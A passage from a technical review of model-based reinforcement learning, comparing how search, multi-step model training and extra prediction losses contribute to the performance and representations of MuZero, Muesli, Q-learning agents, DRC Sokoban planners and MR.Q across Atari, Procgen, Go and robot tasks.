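| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

The simplest variant had a median score of 46.7. An agent that searched during training but not at test time reached 90.3, so test-time search added only about ten points in the typical task. Acrobot and Go were the exceptions. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright for a rare reward, its score fell by two thirds without test-time search. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% without test-time search.

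The simplest variant trained its model to predict one step, while all the others trained theirs to predict five. Part of the rise from 46.7 to 66.7 or 68.5 may therefore come from training on longer predictions, which also changes the encoder, rather than from the search. This doesn't affect the further rise to 90.3, because the variants compared there all trained on five steps.

Even a shallow or small search was useful in training. A tree limited to two steps gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better, and in Minipacman deep trees hurt performance. Two steps is well within the range where He and colleagues found errors close to zero. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an effective policy with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, though larger searches led to much higher scores.

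Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents longer searches in every task but Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual search. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman. Replacing the learned model with a true simulator brought a median gain of only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator contains information that the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

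Search also did little to make up for a lack of experience with new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. With the true simulator, the gains were somewhat larger and performance didn't decline until 3,125 simulations, but scores stayed well below those of agents trained on that kind of maze. Even a perfect model can't help much if the agent's values and policy don't generalize to the new maze.

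### Why the results differ

He et al. found that replacing the learned model with the true one helps a great deal, while Hamrick et al. found that it barely helps. The value network probably explains much of the difference. Without it, the model has to predict rewards over dozens of steps of random play. When the search uses a value network, the model only has to lead it to a position a few moves away that the network can judge, so the true model helps little if the learned model already does this well.

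Search has more left to find in Go than in the other tasks. The outcome of a Go position can depend on one exact sequence of moves, which a policy network can't easily memorise, whereas in many Atari games the trained policy already plays about as well as the search does. The Go board is also fully visible, and most moves change only one point on it. Scale matters too, as Schrittwieser and colleagues trained their Go agent on a million batches of 2,048 positions, while the Cart Pole agents trained on 100,000 batches of 128 and had a latent state of eight numbers.

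The two sets of results are compatible, because the Go agent always searched with its policy prior and its value network. Its success with long searches shows only that the model is good enough for the moves a strong player would consider, not that it can evaluate arbitrary moves. The experiments by He and colleagues didn't include free search in a board game.

Given the limits they found, He and colleagues conjecture that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer representation of values and policies than DQN has, because MuZero computes them through a model that unrolls several steps. This could be true even if the search adds little. Their experiments make the conjecture plausible by weakening another explanation, that the model lets MuZero plan its way to much better policies. But the experiments of Hamrick and colleagues support a third explanation, that search provides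 better training targets and better data. This could explain MuZero's success even if its encoder were no better than DQN's.

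## Does an encoder trained through a model beat one trained model-free?

One way to test this is to train MuZero's network with Q-learning and compare the resulting agent with MuZero. If the two differed only in how errors reach the encoder, the gap between their scores would show which way of training it works better. But switching to Q-learning usually changes several other things, because a Q-learning agent has no search to choose its moves or produce its training targets.

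### MuZero's network with Q-learning

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran this comparison on Ms. Pacman. They replaced MuZero's loss with the Q-learning loss of R2D2, the model-free agent that had held the Atari record, and replaced the value and policy outputs with a single set of Q-values. They kept the network size and amount of training the same. The new agent didn't search during training or testing. It reached the same final score as R2D2, so it was not a weak baseline, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score.

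The two encoders learned from different errors, but MuZero also had policy targets from search, games in which search had chosen the moves, and search during the test. In this game, the score fell by more than a third when Hamrick and colleagues removed search from either the targets or the training moves, even though the model still unrolled five steps in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues could therefore have found a large gap even if both encoders were equally good. The comparison of the Value Prediction Network with DQN has the same weakness.

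### Muesli, a model without deep search

If MuZero's lead comes from deep search, an agent that trains the same kind of model without deep search should perform worse. Hessel and colleagues' agent Muesli allows this test because it samples its moves from its policy network. According to *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021), MuZero and Muesli share a basic loss but compute its targets differently.

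To produce a policy target, Muesli applies its dynamics function once for each action it considers and adds the predicted reward to the discounted predicted value. Subtracting the value of the current state gives the action's advantage, which Muesli rescales to a standard size. The target is then

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\operatorname{clip}(\operatorname{adv}(s,a),-1,1)\bigr)$$

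where π_old is a slightly older version of the policy. If two actions each have a probability of 50% and their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, the target is 73% and 27%. If the model wildly overrates the first action and the advantages come out as 5 and −5, clipping limits the target to 88% and 12%. Muesli also trains its policy directly on observed rewards, and those errors reach the same encoder.

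The table shows results on 57 Atari games after 200 million frames. IMPALA is an earlier model-free agent with a smaller network than MuZero's, and LASER builds on IMPALA. The MuZero score comes from a 2021 version of MuZero Reanalyze, which is stronger than the original.

| Agent | Network | Replayed data in each batch | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | IMPALA type | 87.5% | 431% | – |
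| Muesli | IMPALA type | 75% | 562% | 1,981% |
| Muesli | MuZero type | 80% | 755% | 2,253% |
| Muesli | MuZero type | 95% | 1,041% | 2,524% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | MuZero type | 95% | 1,047% | 2,971% |

With a similar network and the same share of replayed data, Muesli matched MuZero's median score, so deep search is not necessary to reach that level. The two agents' scores still differed widely in some games. MuZero scored about three times as much as Muesli in Asterix, while Muesli scored about twenty times as much as MuZero in Amidar.

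The table also shows why scores from different papers are weak evidence about encoders. Raising the share of replayed data from 80% to 95% lets an agent train four times as much on the same play. This change alone added 286 points to Muesli's median, more than twice the 131-point gap between Muesli and LASER on the smaller network.

Two ablations by Hessel and colleagues come closer to isolating the encoder. In the first, they trained the model to predict one step instead of five, and the score fell. Muesli looks only one step ahead when it computes its targets, so the longer predictions can't have helped by allowing deeper planning. In the second, they kept five steps but didn't train the model to predict policies, and the score fell further. Muesli doesn't use these predicted policies to choose moves or compute targets, so training on them can help only by improving the weights of the encoder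 and the dynamics function, which other parts of the agent use.

The dynamics function also computes the one-step values behind the policy targets, so part of the benefit may come from better targets rather than a better encoder. Another ablation shows that these values matter, because the score fell when Hessel and colleagues replaced the model's action values with ordinary state values in the return estimate. The ablations show that a richer model loss helps, but they didn't include an agent with no model, so we can't tell how far Muesli's score would fall without a model.

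Training through a model is also not enough alone. Hessel and colleagues tested several standard policy-learning methods, including the widely used PPO, with the same network and a model trained on rewards and values. All of them scored well below Muesli. Most of these agents lacked the policy predictions in the model, which were important in the second ablation, but they also used a different rule for improving the policy.

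Search doesn't always produce better targets either. On the smaller network, an agent that used MCTS for its moves and targets did worse than Muesli, and limiting its search depth helped. Hessel and colleagues suspect that small models are too inaccurate for deep search. In 9 × 9 Go, Muesli won about 75% of its games against the program Pachi without deep search, but an MCTS agent did better. Adding search to Muesli only for the test games made up part of the difference.

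### Levels the agent has never seen

An encoder that captures how a game works should also be useful in new levels. Anand and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained each agent on 500 levels for 30 million frames and tested it on other levels.

The Q-learning agent used the same code, network architecture and replay method as MuZero, but instead of searching, it chose the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random exploration. To keep the architecture the same, it computed each Q-value as a predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state, as the Value Prediction Network does. The "model-free" baseline therefore had a dynamics function, which it unrolled for one step during training. A second version unrolled the dynamics function for five steps, as MuZero does, but still didn't search.

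The scores in the table are averages over the 16 games, scaled so that 0 is a reference minimum and 1 a reference maximum for each game. Some agents had an additional reconstruction, latent prediction or contrastive loss. The contrastive loss trains the model to tell the true future observation from unrelated ones.

| Agent | Steps unrolled in training | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
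| Q-learning | 1 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning | 5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning with reconstruction | 5 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 5 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with latent prediction | 5 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The baseline was strong. It scored 0.36, slightly above the 0.345 that PLR, a specialised model-free method, reached with 200 million frames. On new levels, MuZero scores 0.14 higher than this baseline. Training the model for five steps instead of one, without any search, adds 0.09, or nearly two thirds of that gap. It also adds 0.09 on the training levels, but that is only 43% of the 0.21 gap there. The rest of each gap comes from the search and everything that depends on it, including MuZero's policy targets, which also train the encoder.

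The two-thirds figure depends heavily on one game. In Chaser, the longer model raised the Q-learning agent's score on new levels from 0.17 to 0.68, which is almost half of the total improvement across all 16 games. Without Chaser, the averages are about 0.37 for Q-learning, 0.41 with the longer model and 0.52 for MuZero, so the longer model accounts for little more than a quarter of the gap. In Miner, the longer model lowered the score from 0.23 to 0.15, while MuZero reached 0.59.

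MuZero itself scored only 0.24 in Chaser and 0.31 in Fruitbot, where the Q-learning agent with the longer model scored 0.72. Anand and colleagues attribute MuZero's low scores to planning with an inaccurate model. This fits their decoder results, which failed to track the player's character in Chaser when MuZero's model predicted five steps ahead. Adding the contrastive loss raised MuZero's score in Chaser to 0.89. A bad model can hide the benefits of a good encoder because search passes the model's errors on to the agent's moves and policy targets.

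The Q-learning agent with a five-step model and a reconstruction loss also beat ordinary MuZero on new levels, 0.54 to 0.50, without searching. Its three runs ranged from 0.45 to 0.54, so the lead is uncertain. But the result suggests that training the encoder and dynamics function better can help about as much here as MuZero's search does.

The number of training levels mattered more than any of these differences. The next table gives MuZero's scores on new levels.

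| Training levels | No additional loss | Contrastive | Reconstruction | Latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Ordinary MuZero scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on its training levels in every row, so the table shows differences in generalisation, not in how well the agent learned those levels. With only ten training levels, the agent failed almost completely on new ones, whichever loss it used. Apart from the row for 500 levels, these results come from one or two runs each. Anand and colleagues didn't vary the number of levels for the Q-learning agents, so it's unclear whether the benefit of training through a model grows with the variety of the data.

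### New tasks for a robot arm

In Procgen, the goal of each game stays the same from level to level. Anand and colleagues also tested transfer to new goals in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up an object. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and measured their success rate on other tasks, first without practice and then after 10 million frames of further training.

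| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Without practice on the new tasks, MuZero did better than Q-learning but still failed most of the time. After training on 45 tasks and practising the new ones, MuZero reached a final success rate no higher than Q-learning's. Latent prediction was one of the losses that helped most in Procgen, but with 10 training tasks here it lowered MuZero's success rate after practice from 94.1% to 51.3%.

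Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. One is that MuZero's encoder, if trained only on errors from the training tasks, learns to emphasise the features that matter for those tasks, and a new task may depend on other features. For example, an object's colour doesn't affect the reward for pushing it, but it would matter if the new task were to pick up the red one. The agent also has to discover what earns a reward in the new task, and a better encoder may not help much with that.

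### Exchanging encoders between agents

Moving a trained encoder from one agent to another is a more direct test. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) does this with MuZero and a matched Q-learning agent. Each agent first explored without a task, earning a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Each then trained on real tasks, starting with some of the pre-trained parts. The encoders had the same architecture, so either agent could start with the other's encoder and the networks that make predictions from its output. The MuZero agent could also keep its own dynamics function.

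The table shows results in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, after a million steps of training on the task. The score is a geometric average of how often the agent unlocked each achievement during training, which gives rare achievements more weight. The reward measures how well the agent did at the end of training.

| Pre-training | Training on the task | Score | Reward |
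|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| None | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison of the encoders, because both agents used Q-learning on the task and kept the same kinds of parts. Starting from MuZero's parts gave a higher score but a lower final reward. One possible explanation is that the agent inherited exploratory behaviour that unlocked rare achievements early on, but that Q-learning then failed to build on it.

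MuZero did far better when it kept everything from its own pre-training. To see which parts mattered, Walker and colleagues reset them one after another. Performance dropped when they reset the dynamics function and again when they reset the policy network. Resetting the networks that predict rewards and values from the encoded latent state made no apparent difference. Much of what MuZero carried over to the task was therefore outside the encoder.

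Even the fair comparison has two confounds. MuZero explored more effectively during pre-training, so its encoder learned from more varied data. MuZero also had a latent-prediction loss, so any advantage its encoder has may not come from predicting rewards, values and policies.

In Meta-World, where the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, pre-training helped much less. MuZero with pre-training had a small lead over MuZero without it for about the first 20 million frames. Pre-training with Q-learning seemed to make later learning worse than starting from random weights.

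### Dividing the credit

The table summarises what differed in each comparison. In all of them, each agent also learned from its own play, so a better agent saw different situations from a worse one.

| Comparison | Errors that train the encoder | Search | Targets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero and Q-learning in Ms. Pacman | different loss | MuZero only | different | same size, different outputs |
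| MuZero and Muesli in Atari | same basic loss, but Muesli adds a policy gradient | MuZero only | different | very similar |
| Muesli with a five-step and a one-step model | different number of steps | no deep search | same method | same |
| Q-learning with a five-step and a one-step model in Procgen | different number of steps | none | same method | same |
| MuZero and Q-learning with a five-step model in Procgen | MuZero adds policy errors | MuZero only | different | MuZero adds a policy output |
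| MuZero and Q-learning pre-training in Crafter | different loss, and MuZero adds latent prediction | MuZero only | different | same encoder |

A researcher could remove the difference in data by training both encoders on the same recorded play and then freezing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar design for one of its agents, whose encoder and model learn from a million random steps and then stay fixed while the agent learns values. The paper also builds its planning agents on a common model-free agent, which keeps much of the architecture constant. Using this design to train one encoder with MuZero's loss and another with Q-learning would compare the encoders themselves.

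The best evidence comes from the two comparisons that change only the number of unrolled steps. Longer unrolling helped both Muesli and the Q-learning agent, so training through a model improves what an agent learns even if it never searches deeply. In Procgen, this improvement accounts for a quarter to two thirds of MuZero's lead on new levels, depending on whether the average includes Chaser.

That range could overstate the encoder's share, because longer unrolling may also improve the dynamics function, which the Q-learning agent uses to compute its Q-values. It could also understate the share, because the baseline's one-step model may already improve its encoder, or MuZero's policy targets may improve the encoder further.

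The contribution of search is easier to measure. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's median score fell by about a third when search was used only to compute targets or only to choose moves during training. Muesli's results suggest that much of the benefit of search comes from good policy targets, which don't require deep search on Atari. In Go, deep search still gives an advantage that Muesli's training doesn't fully replace.

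## Do model-free agents learn similar representations?

Comparing the training losses gives a first indication of whether model-free training produces the same kind of encoder as MuZero's, because the losses determine which differences between states an encoder has to keep. The agents' scores can't show whether their encoders are similar.

### What each unrolled step adds

Tian and colleagues name three ingredients in MuZero's way of learning representations: stacked observations, predictions from the current latent state, and the same predictions at later time steps. Setting the number of unrolled steps K to 0 removes only the last ingredient and leaves

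$$l_t=l^v(z_t,v^0_t)+l^p(\pi_t,p^0_t)$$

The reward term disappears because the dynamics function predicts rewards. The remaining loss resembles that of an actor-critic agent, a model-free design with one output for the policy and another for the value. MuZero gets its targets from search, while an actor-critic agent gets them from observed rewards, but both train the encoder only through errors in predicting the current value and policy.

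States C and D from the discussion of bisimulation show what this leaves out. C gives 9 points immediately and D gives 10 a step later, so both have a value of 9. If the choice of action makes no difference in either state, an encoder can merge them without error at K = 0. With one unrolled step, the model should predict a reward of 9 and a next value of 0 from C, but a reward of 0 and a next value of 10 from D. If the two states are equally common, the best predictions from a merged latent state are a reward of 4.5 and a next value of 5, which leave squared errors of 20.25 and 25.

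If two states have the same value and best action and differ only in the reward for going left, DQN has to represent them differently, but an actor-critic agent doesn't.

| Training loss | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Value and best action (K = 0) | may merge | may merge |
| Q-values of all actions | must separate | may merge |
| MuZero's loss with K = 1 | must separate if the data include left | must separate |

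An encoder that can merge two states won't necessarily do so. The agent learns C's value directly from a reward. Unless it adds up several real rewards, it can learn D's value only after it has learned the value of the state that follows D. For a while the two value targets differ, so even a value loss trains the encoder to tell C from D. Nothing in the loss later forces the encoder to discard the difference.

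The loss also doesn't determine how a network computes its outputs. In a puzzle where the right first move depends on what happens ten moves later, a network might work out those ten moves internally, even though its loss depends only on the first move it outputs.

### Plans inside a model-free Sokoban agent

Sokoban is such a puzzle. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well. DRC has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one move to the next. Each layer is a grid with the same shape as the board and stores 32 numbers for every square. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called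 a tick. In the terms used so far, these layers belong to the encoder, since they turn a history of observations into the latent state from which the agent computes its policy and value.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chose among five answers: the four directions and "never". It received only the 32 numbers for its square, so it had just 160 weights and could do little of the computation itself. These probes did far better than probes fitted to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square concerned.

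These facts are about the future, while the agent's outputs require only the next move, so the latent state contains more than the minimum for K = 0. Decoding the answers over the whole board usually gives connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons a blocked route for a longer one.

Extra computation improves the agent's plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its recurrent layers ran 15 more times, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the number of runs increased. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read more accurately also solved more additional levels when given time to think. More simulations give MuZero a similar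 benefit in some games, but it needs a separate search procedure to run them.

### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the latent state. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added the probe's vector for "never" to each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads into it. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits using vectors from untrained, random probes.

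| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results varied widely between probes, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, the trained vectors worked much better than the random vectors in every layer, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the rest of the plan changed to match the edit. The published probes and decoders for MuZero lack this kind of test, so the evidence about how this model-free agent uses its latent state is stronger than the evidence about how MuZero uses its own.

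### Part of a transition model

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the inside of another DRC agent without needing probes. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers per square. Each of these numbers forms a grid across the board, called a channel, which makes 96 channels in total. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Some path channels hold moves for the near future, and others hold moves more than ten steps away. Storing the distant moves separately is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

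To test this reading, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

The weights that connect these channels contain part of the rules of movement. Suppose a box stands in column 2 and its target is in column 5 of the same row. The agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3 and 4. One set of weights extends a "right" activation from column 2 to columns 3 and 4, and another extends one backward from the target. Walls produce negative activations, which stop the extension and then spread back along the route. The blocked plan fades, and an alternative can replace it. If two routes remain, the stronger one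 suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other trained networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed single actions by editing the channels. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. The agent-movement channels affect the agent's actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude steps with a push. The lower rates for movement are therefore consistent with the high success rates in the first experiment, where the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes.

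So training on values and policies can produce knowledge of what actions do, but in a different form from MuZero's. MuZero's dynamics function accepts any action and returns a latent state with its own reward and value, while DRC has no input for a hypothetical action and develops a few candidate routes inside its latent state. MuZero's encoder also only has to describe the starting position well enough for the dynamics function to predict what follows, whereas DRC's latent state has to contain the finished plan. A linear probe for moves far in the future could therefore do worse on MuZero's encoded latent states, even if MuZero predicts the game better.

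DRC's architecture probably helps a lot because it applies the same weights at every square. A push in Sokoban works the same way everywhere, so one small set of weights can represent the rule for pushing across the whole board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary residual network and in a DRC agent that plays a small Pacman game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

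An early result from Atari was less encouraging. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) used linear probes to predict facts about the game from the latent states of agents trained for 50 million frames with PPO, a model-free method. The probes did poorly compared with the baselines. The paper calls this a first attempt that needs more study. Many Atari games also reward quick reactions more than long plans.

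### Why values and dynamics can share features

There is a mathematical reason to expect some overlap. Suppose that an agent describes each state and action by a list of features z, and estimates the value as a weighted sum zᵀw. A model-free agent fits this sum to the reward plus the discounted value of the next step, r + γz′ᵀw. In linear regression, fitting a sum gives the same weights as fitting its parts separately and adding the results. If w_r are the weights that best predict the reward and W is the matrix that best predicts the next features, the final weights must satisfy

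$$w=w_r+\gamma Ww=w_r+\gamma Ww_r+\gamma^2W^2w_r+\dots$$

The sum on the right is what an agent gets by unrolling a linear model and adding up the predicted rewards. Suppose a single feature has a reward weight of 1 and halves at every step. With γ = 0.9, the model gives 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + …, or about 1.82. The model-free equation w = 1 + 0.45w has the same solution. With fixed features and linear predictions, a model therefore doesn't change the values. Any advantage has to come from learning different features or dropping the linear assumptions.

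In *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018) tested whether the features a value network learns are also good for predicting what happens next. They trained agents with PPO on simulated control tasks and took the 32 numbers in the value network's last hidden layer as features. A separate linear dynamics model learned to predict the next features from the current ones and the action. Training alternated between the two models, and updating the value network often lowered the dynamics model's error, especially early on.

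This fits the idea that values and dynamics need similar features, but the error could also have fallen because the features became redundant. If the value network made all 32 features nearly proportional to the value, the dynamics model would in effect have only one number to predict, even though the features contained less about the environment. Barron and colleagues normalised the features, so the error can't have fallen merely because the features shrank, but normalising doesn't prevent redundancy. Measuring how well the same features predict the true state would distinguish the two explanations.

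### MR.Q, a model-free agent with a model-trained encoder

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear result to design an agent between the model-free and model-based types. The agent, MR.Q (Model-based Representations for Q-learning), trains its encoder to predict what happens next, then learns values and a policy from the resulting latent states, without ever planning.

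The encoder f turns a state into a latent state, and a second network g combines this with an action. A single linear layer then predicts the next latent state z̃, the reward r̃ and a number d̃ that indicates whether the episode ends. Training unrolls these predictions along recorded actions, as in MuZero. The loss over H steps is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\lambda_r\,\text{CE}(\tilde r^t,r^t)+\lambda_z\lVert\tilde z^t-\bar z^t\rVert^2+\lambda_d(\tilde d^t-d^t)^2\right]$$

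CE is the cross-entropy, and the λs weight the terms. The target z̄ comes from an older copy of the encoder, which helps prevent collapse. The value and policy errors train only the value and policy networks, not the encoder. Like MuZero, MR.Q trains its encoder to predict rewards several steps ahead, but it replaces MuZero's value and policy errors with errors in predicting latent states and the end of the episode.

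Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such predictions are enough in the ideal case. If the latent state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next latent state, the exact value of any policy that depends only on the latent state is a function of the latent state and action. This condition is close to the bisimulation condition, so a perfectly trained encoder would separate A from B and C from D, provided the data include going left.

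In the linear case, they also bounded the error in the value when the predictions are imperfect. The bound multiplies the largest prediction error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. If the error in the reward is 0.01 and errors in the next features could change the value by 0.04, the value may be wrong by up to (0.01 + 0.04) × 100 = 5.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments with the same settings. It had the best overall scores on the 28 simulated robot tasks of the DeepMind Control suite, both from joint positions and speeds and from images. On five Gym locomotion tasks, it scored slightly below TD7, a specialised model-free agent. On 57 Atari games, it beat DQN and PPO but lost to DreamerV3, whose model has 40 times as many parameters.

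Their ablations provide more evidence about the encoder. The table shows how much each alteration changed the average score. For Gym, 1 is the score of TD3, an older model-free agent. For DMC, 1 is the maximum reward, and for Atari, it is the human score.

| Alteration | Gym | DMC, joint data | DMC, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error alone trains the encoder | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
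| Predictions cover only one step | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Value is a linear function of the features | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |

Training the encoder only through the value function made the agent worse on all four benchmarks. The rest of the agent stayed the same and no search was involved, so this comparison avoids a major weakness of comparing MuZero with Q-learning. The two encoders evidently differ in a way that affects performance, but we can't tell from the scores what the difference is. Longer unrolling mattered mainly in Atari.

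In theory, MR.Q's features are meant to let a linear function compute the value. In practice, the agent did far worse with a linear value function (last row), so the latent state seems to contain the information needed for good values in a form that requires a nonlinear network to extract.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) tested the effect of removing parts of the loss on a task where the agent steers a spacecraft. The return was 10,492 with the full loss, 10,455 without reward prediction and 10,630 without latent prediction. These differences are small compared with the spread between runs. With no encoder loss, the return fell to 2,987, but that encoder kept its random initial weights, so it didn't learn from values either. On this task, latent prediction and reward prediction could each replace the other. The task gives an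 informative reward at every step, and the paper warns that the result may not hold when rewards are rare.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* that representations, not planning, explain much of the success of model-based agents. They trained MR.Q on many tasks at once and found that it matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a learned world model. But TD3 without an encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tested it, so MR.Q's encoder may not be why it did well against Newt. The comparison between MR.Q and TD3 is more informative. MR.Q did better in three of the four groups and about equally well in the other.

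They also added predictive losses to PPO on two simulated running tasks. The losses improved PPO at all four network sizes, while enlarging the network without them helped little or not at all. This suggests that ordinary model-free training did not learn some useful features even when the network was large enough to represent them.

### Predictions that no one chose

The designers of MR.Q and MuZero chose what their agents predict. DiscoRL, the automatically discovered learning rule that outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari, leaves part of that choice to the discovery process. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), each agent produces extra predictions that have no meaning at first. Another neural network, the meta-network, sets the loss for these predictions and for the policy. The discovery process trains many agents with the same meta-network and adjusts the meta-network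 to improve their performance.

The resulting predictions cover large rewards and the policy's future entropy, which measures how evenly it will spread probability over actions. A state's value determines neither. Without discounting, one reward of 10 and ten rewards of 1 have the same value, but only the first is a large-reward event. An encoder that supports these predictions therefore has to separate some states that a value loss could merge. MuZero's unrolled policy predictions also contain information about future entropy, since it can be calculated from the predicted probabilities.

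This evidence comes from Disco57, an early version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, points out that the stronger Disco103 didn't receive the same analysis. Luo's experiments erase or replace Disco103's recurrent memory, but that memory belongs to the learning rule and records the course of training. It is separate from the agent's latent state, so the experiments don't show what the encoder contains.

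### The missing direct comparison

No study appears to have fitted the same probes to a MuZero-type agent and a model-free agent on the same task. *Visualizing MuZero Models* and Guei and colleagues examined only MuZero agents, the Sokoban studies examined model-free ones, and Walker and colleagues swapped encoders between the two types but compared only performance.

In the closest work, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained three agents on Sokoban: MuZero, DRC and IMPALA, a model-free agent with no sign of planning. For each agent, they used a separate network to predict its next five actions from the current board and move, with or without information from inside the agent. Adding this information raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87% for MuZero, but led to only moderate gains for DRC and IMPALA.

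However, the information from MuZero was the most visited line of its search, which already lists likely future actions with predicted boards and rewards, while the information from DRC and IMPALA was hidden-layer activations. The experiment thus compares an explicit plan with raw activations and provides little evidence about MuZero's encoder. Chung and colleagues also replaced MuZero's usual model with one that learns to predict the board itself.

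That change matters most in their second test. They painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and used a network to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Giving the network MuZero's search plan improved its predictions, but giving it activations from DRC or IMPALA didn't. Chung and colleagues suspect that the model-free agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect the reward. But the predicting network could already see the square on the board, so activations might not have helped even if they contained its position. With IMPALA, predictions improved slightly when the network also received activations from earlier layers, which suggests that the position is easier to find there than in the last layer. MuZero's model was trained to predict the whole board, including the blue square. An ordinary MuZero has no such loss, so its training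 would do as little as a model-free agent's to make the encoder keep the square.

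## Do extra prediction losses improve the encoder?

When rewards are rare, MuZero's losses give the encoder very little information. In 2019, MuZero scored 0 in both Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. Random play in Pitfall averages −229 because the character keeps running into hazards, while a human tester scored 6,464 by collecting treasure. MuZero's score of 0 therefore suggests it learned to avoid the hazards but found no treasure.

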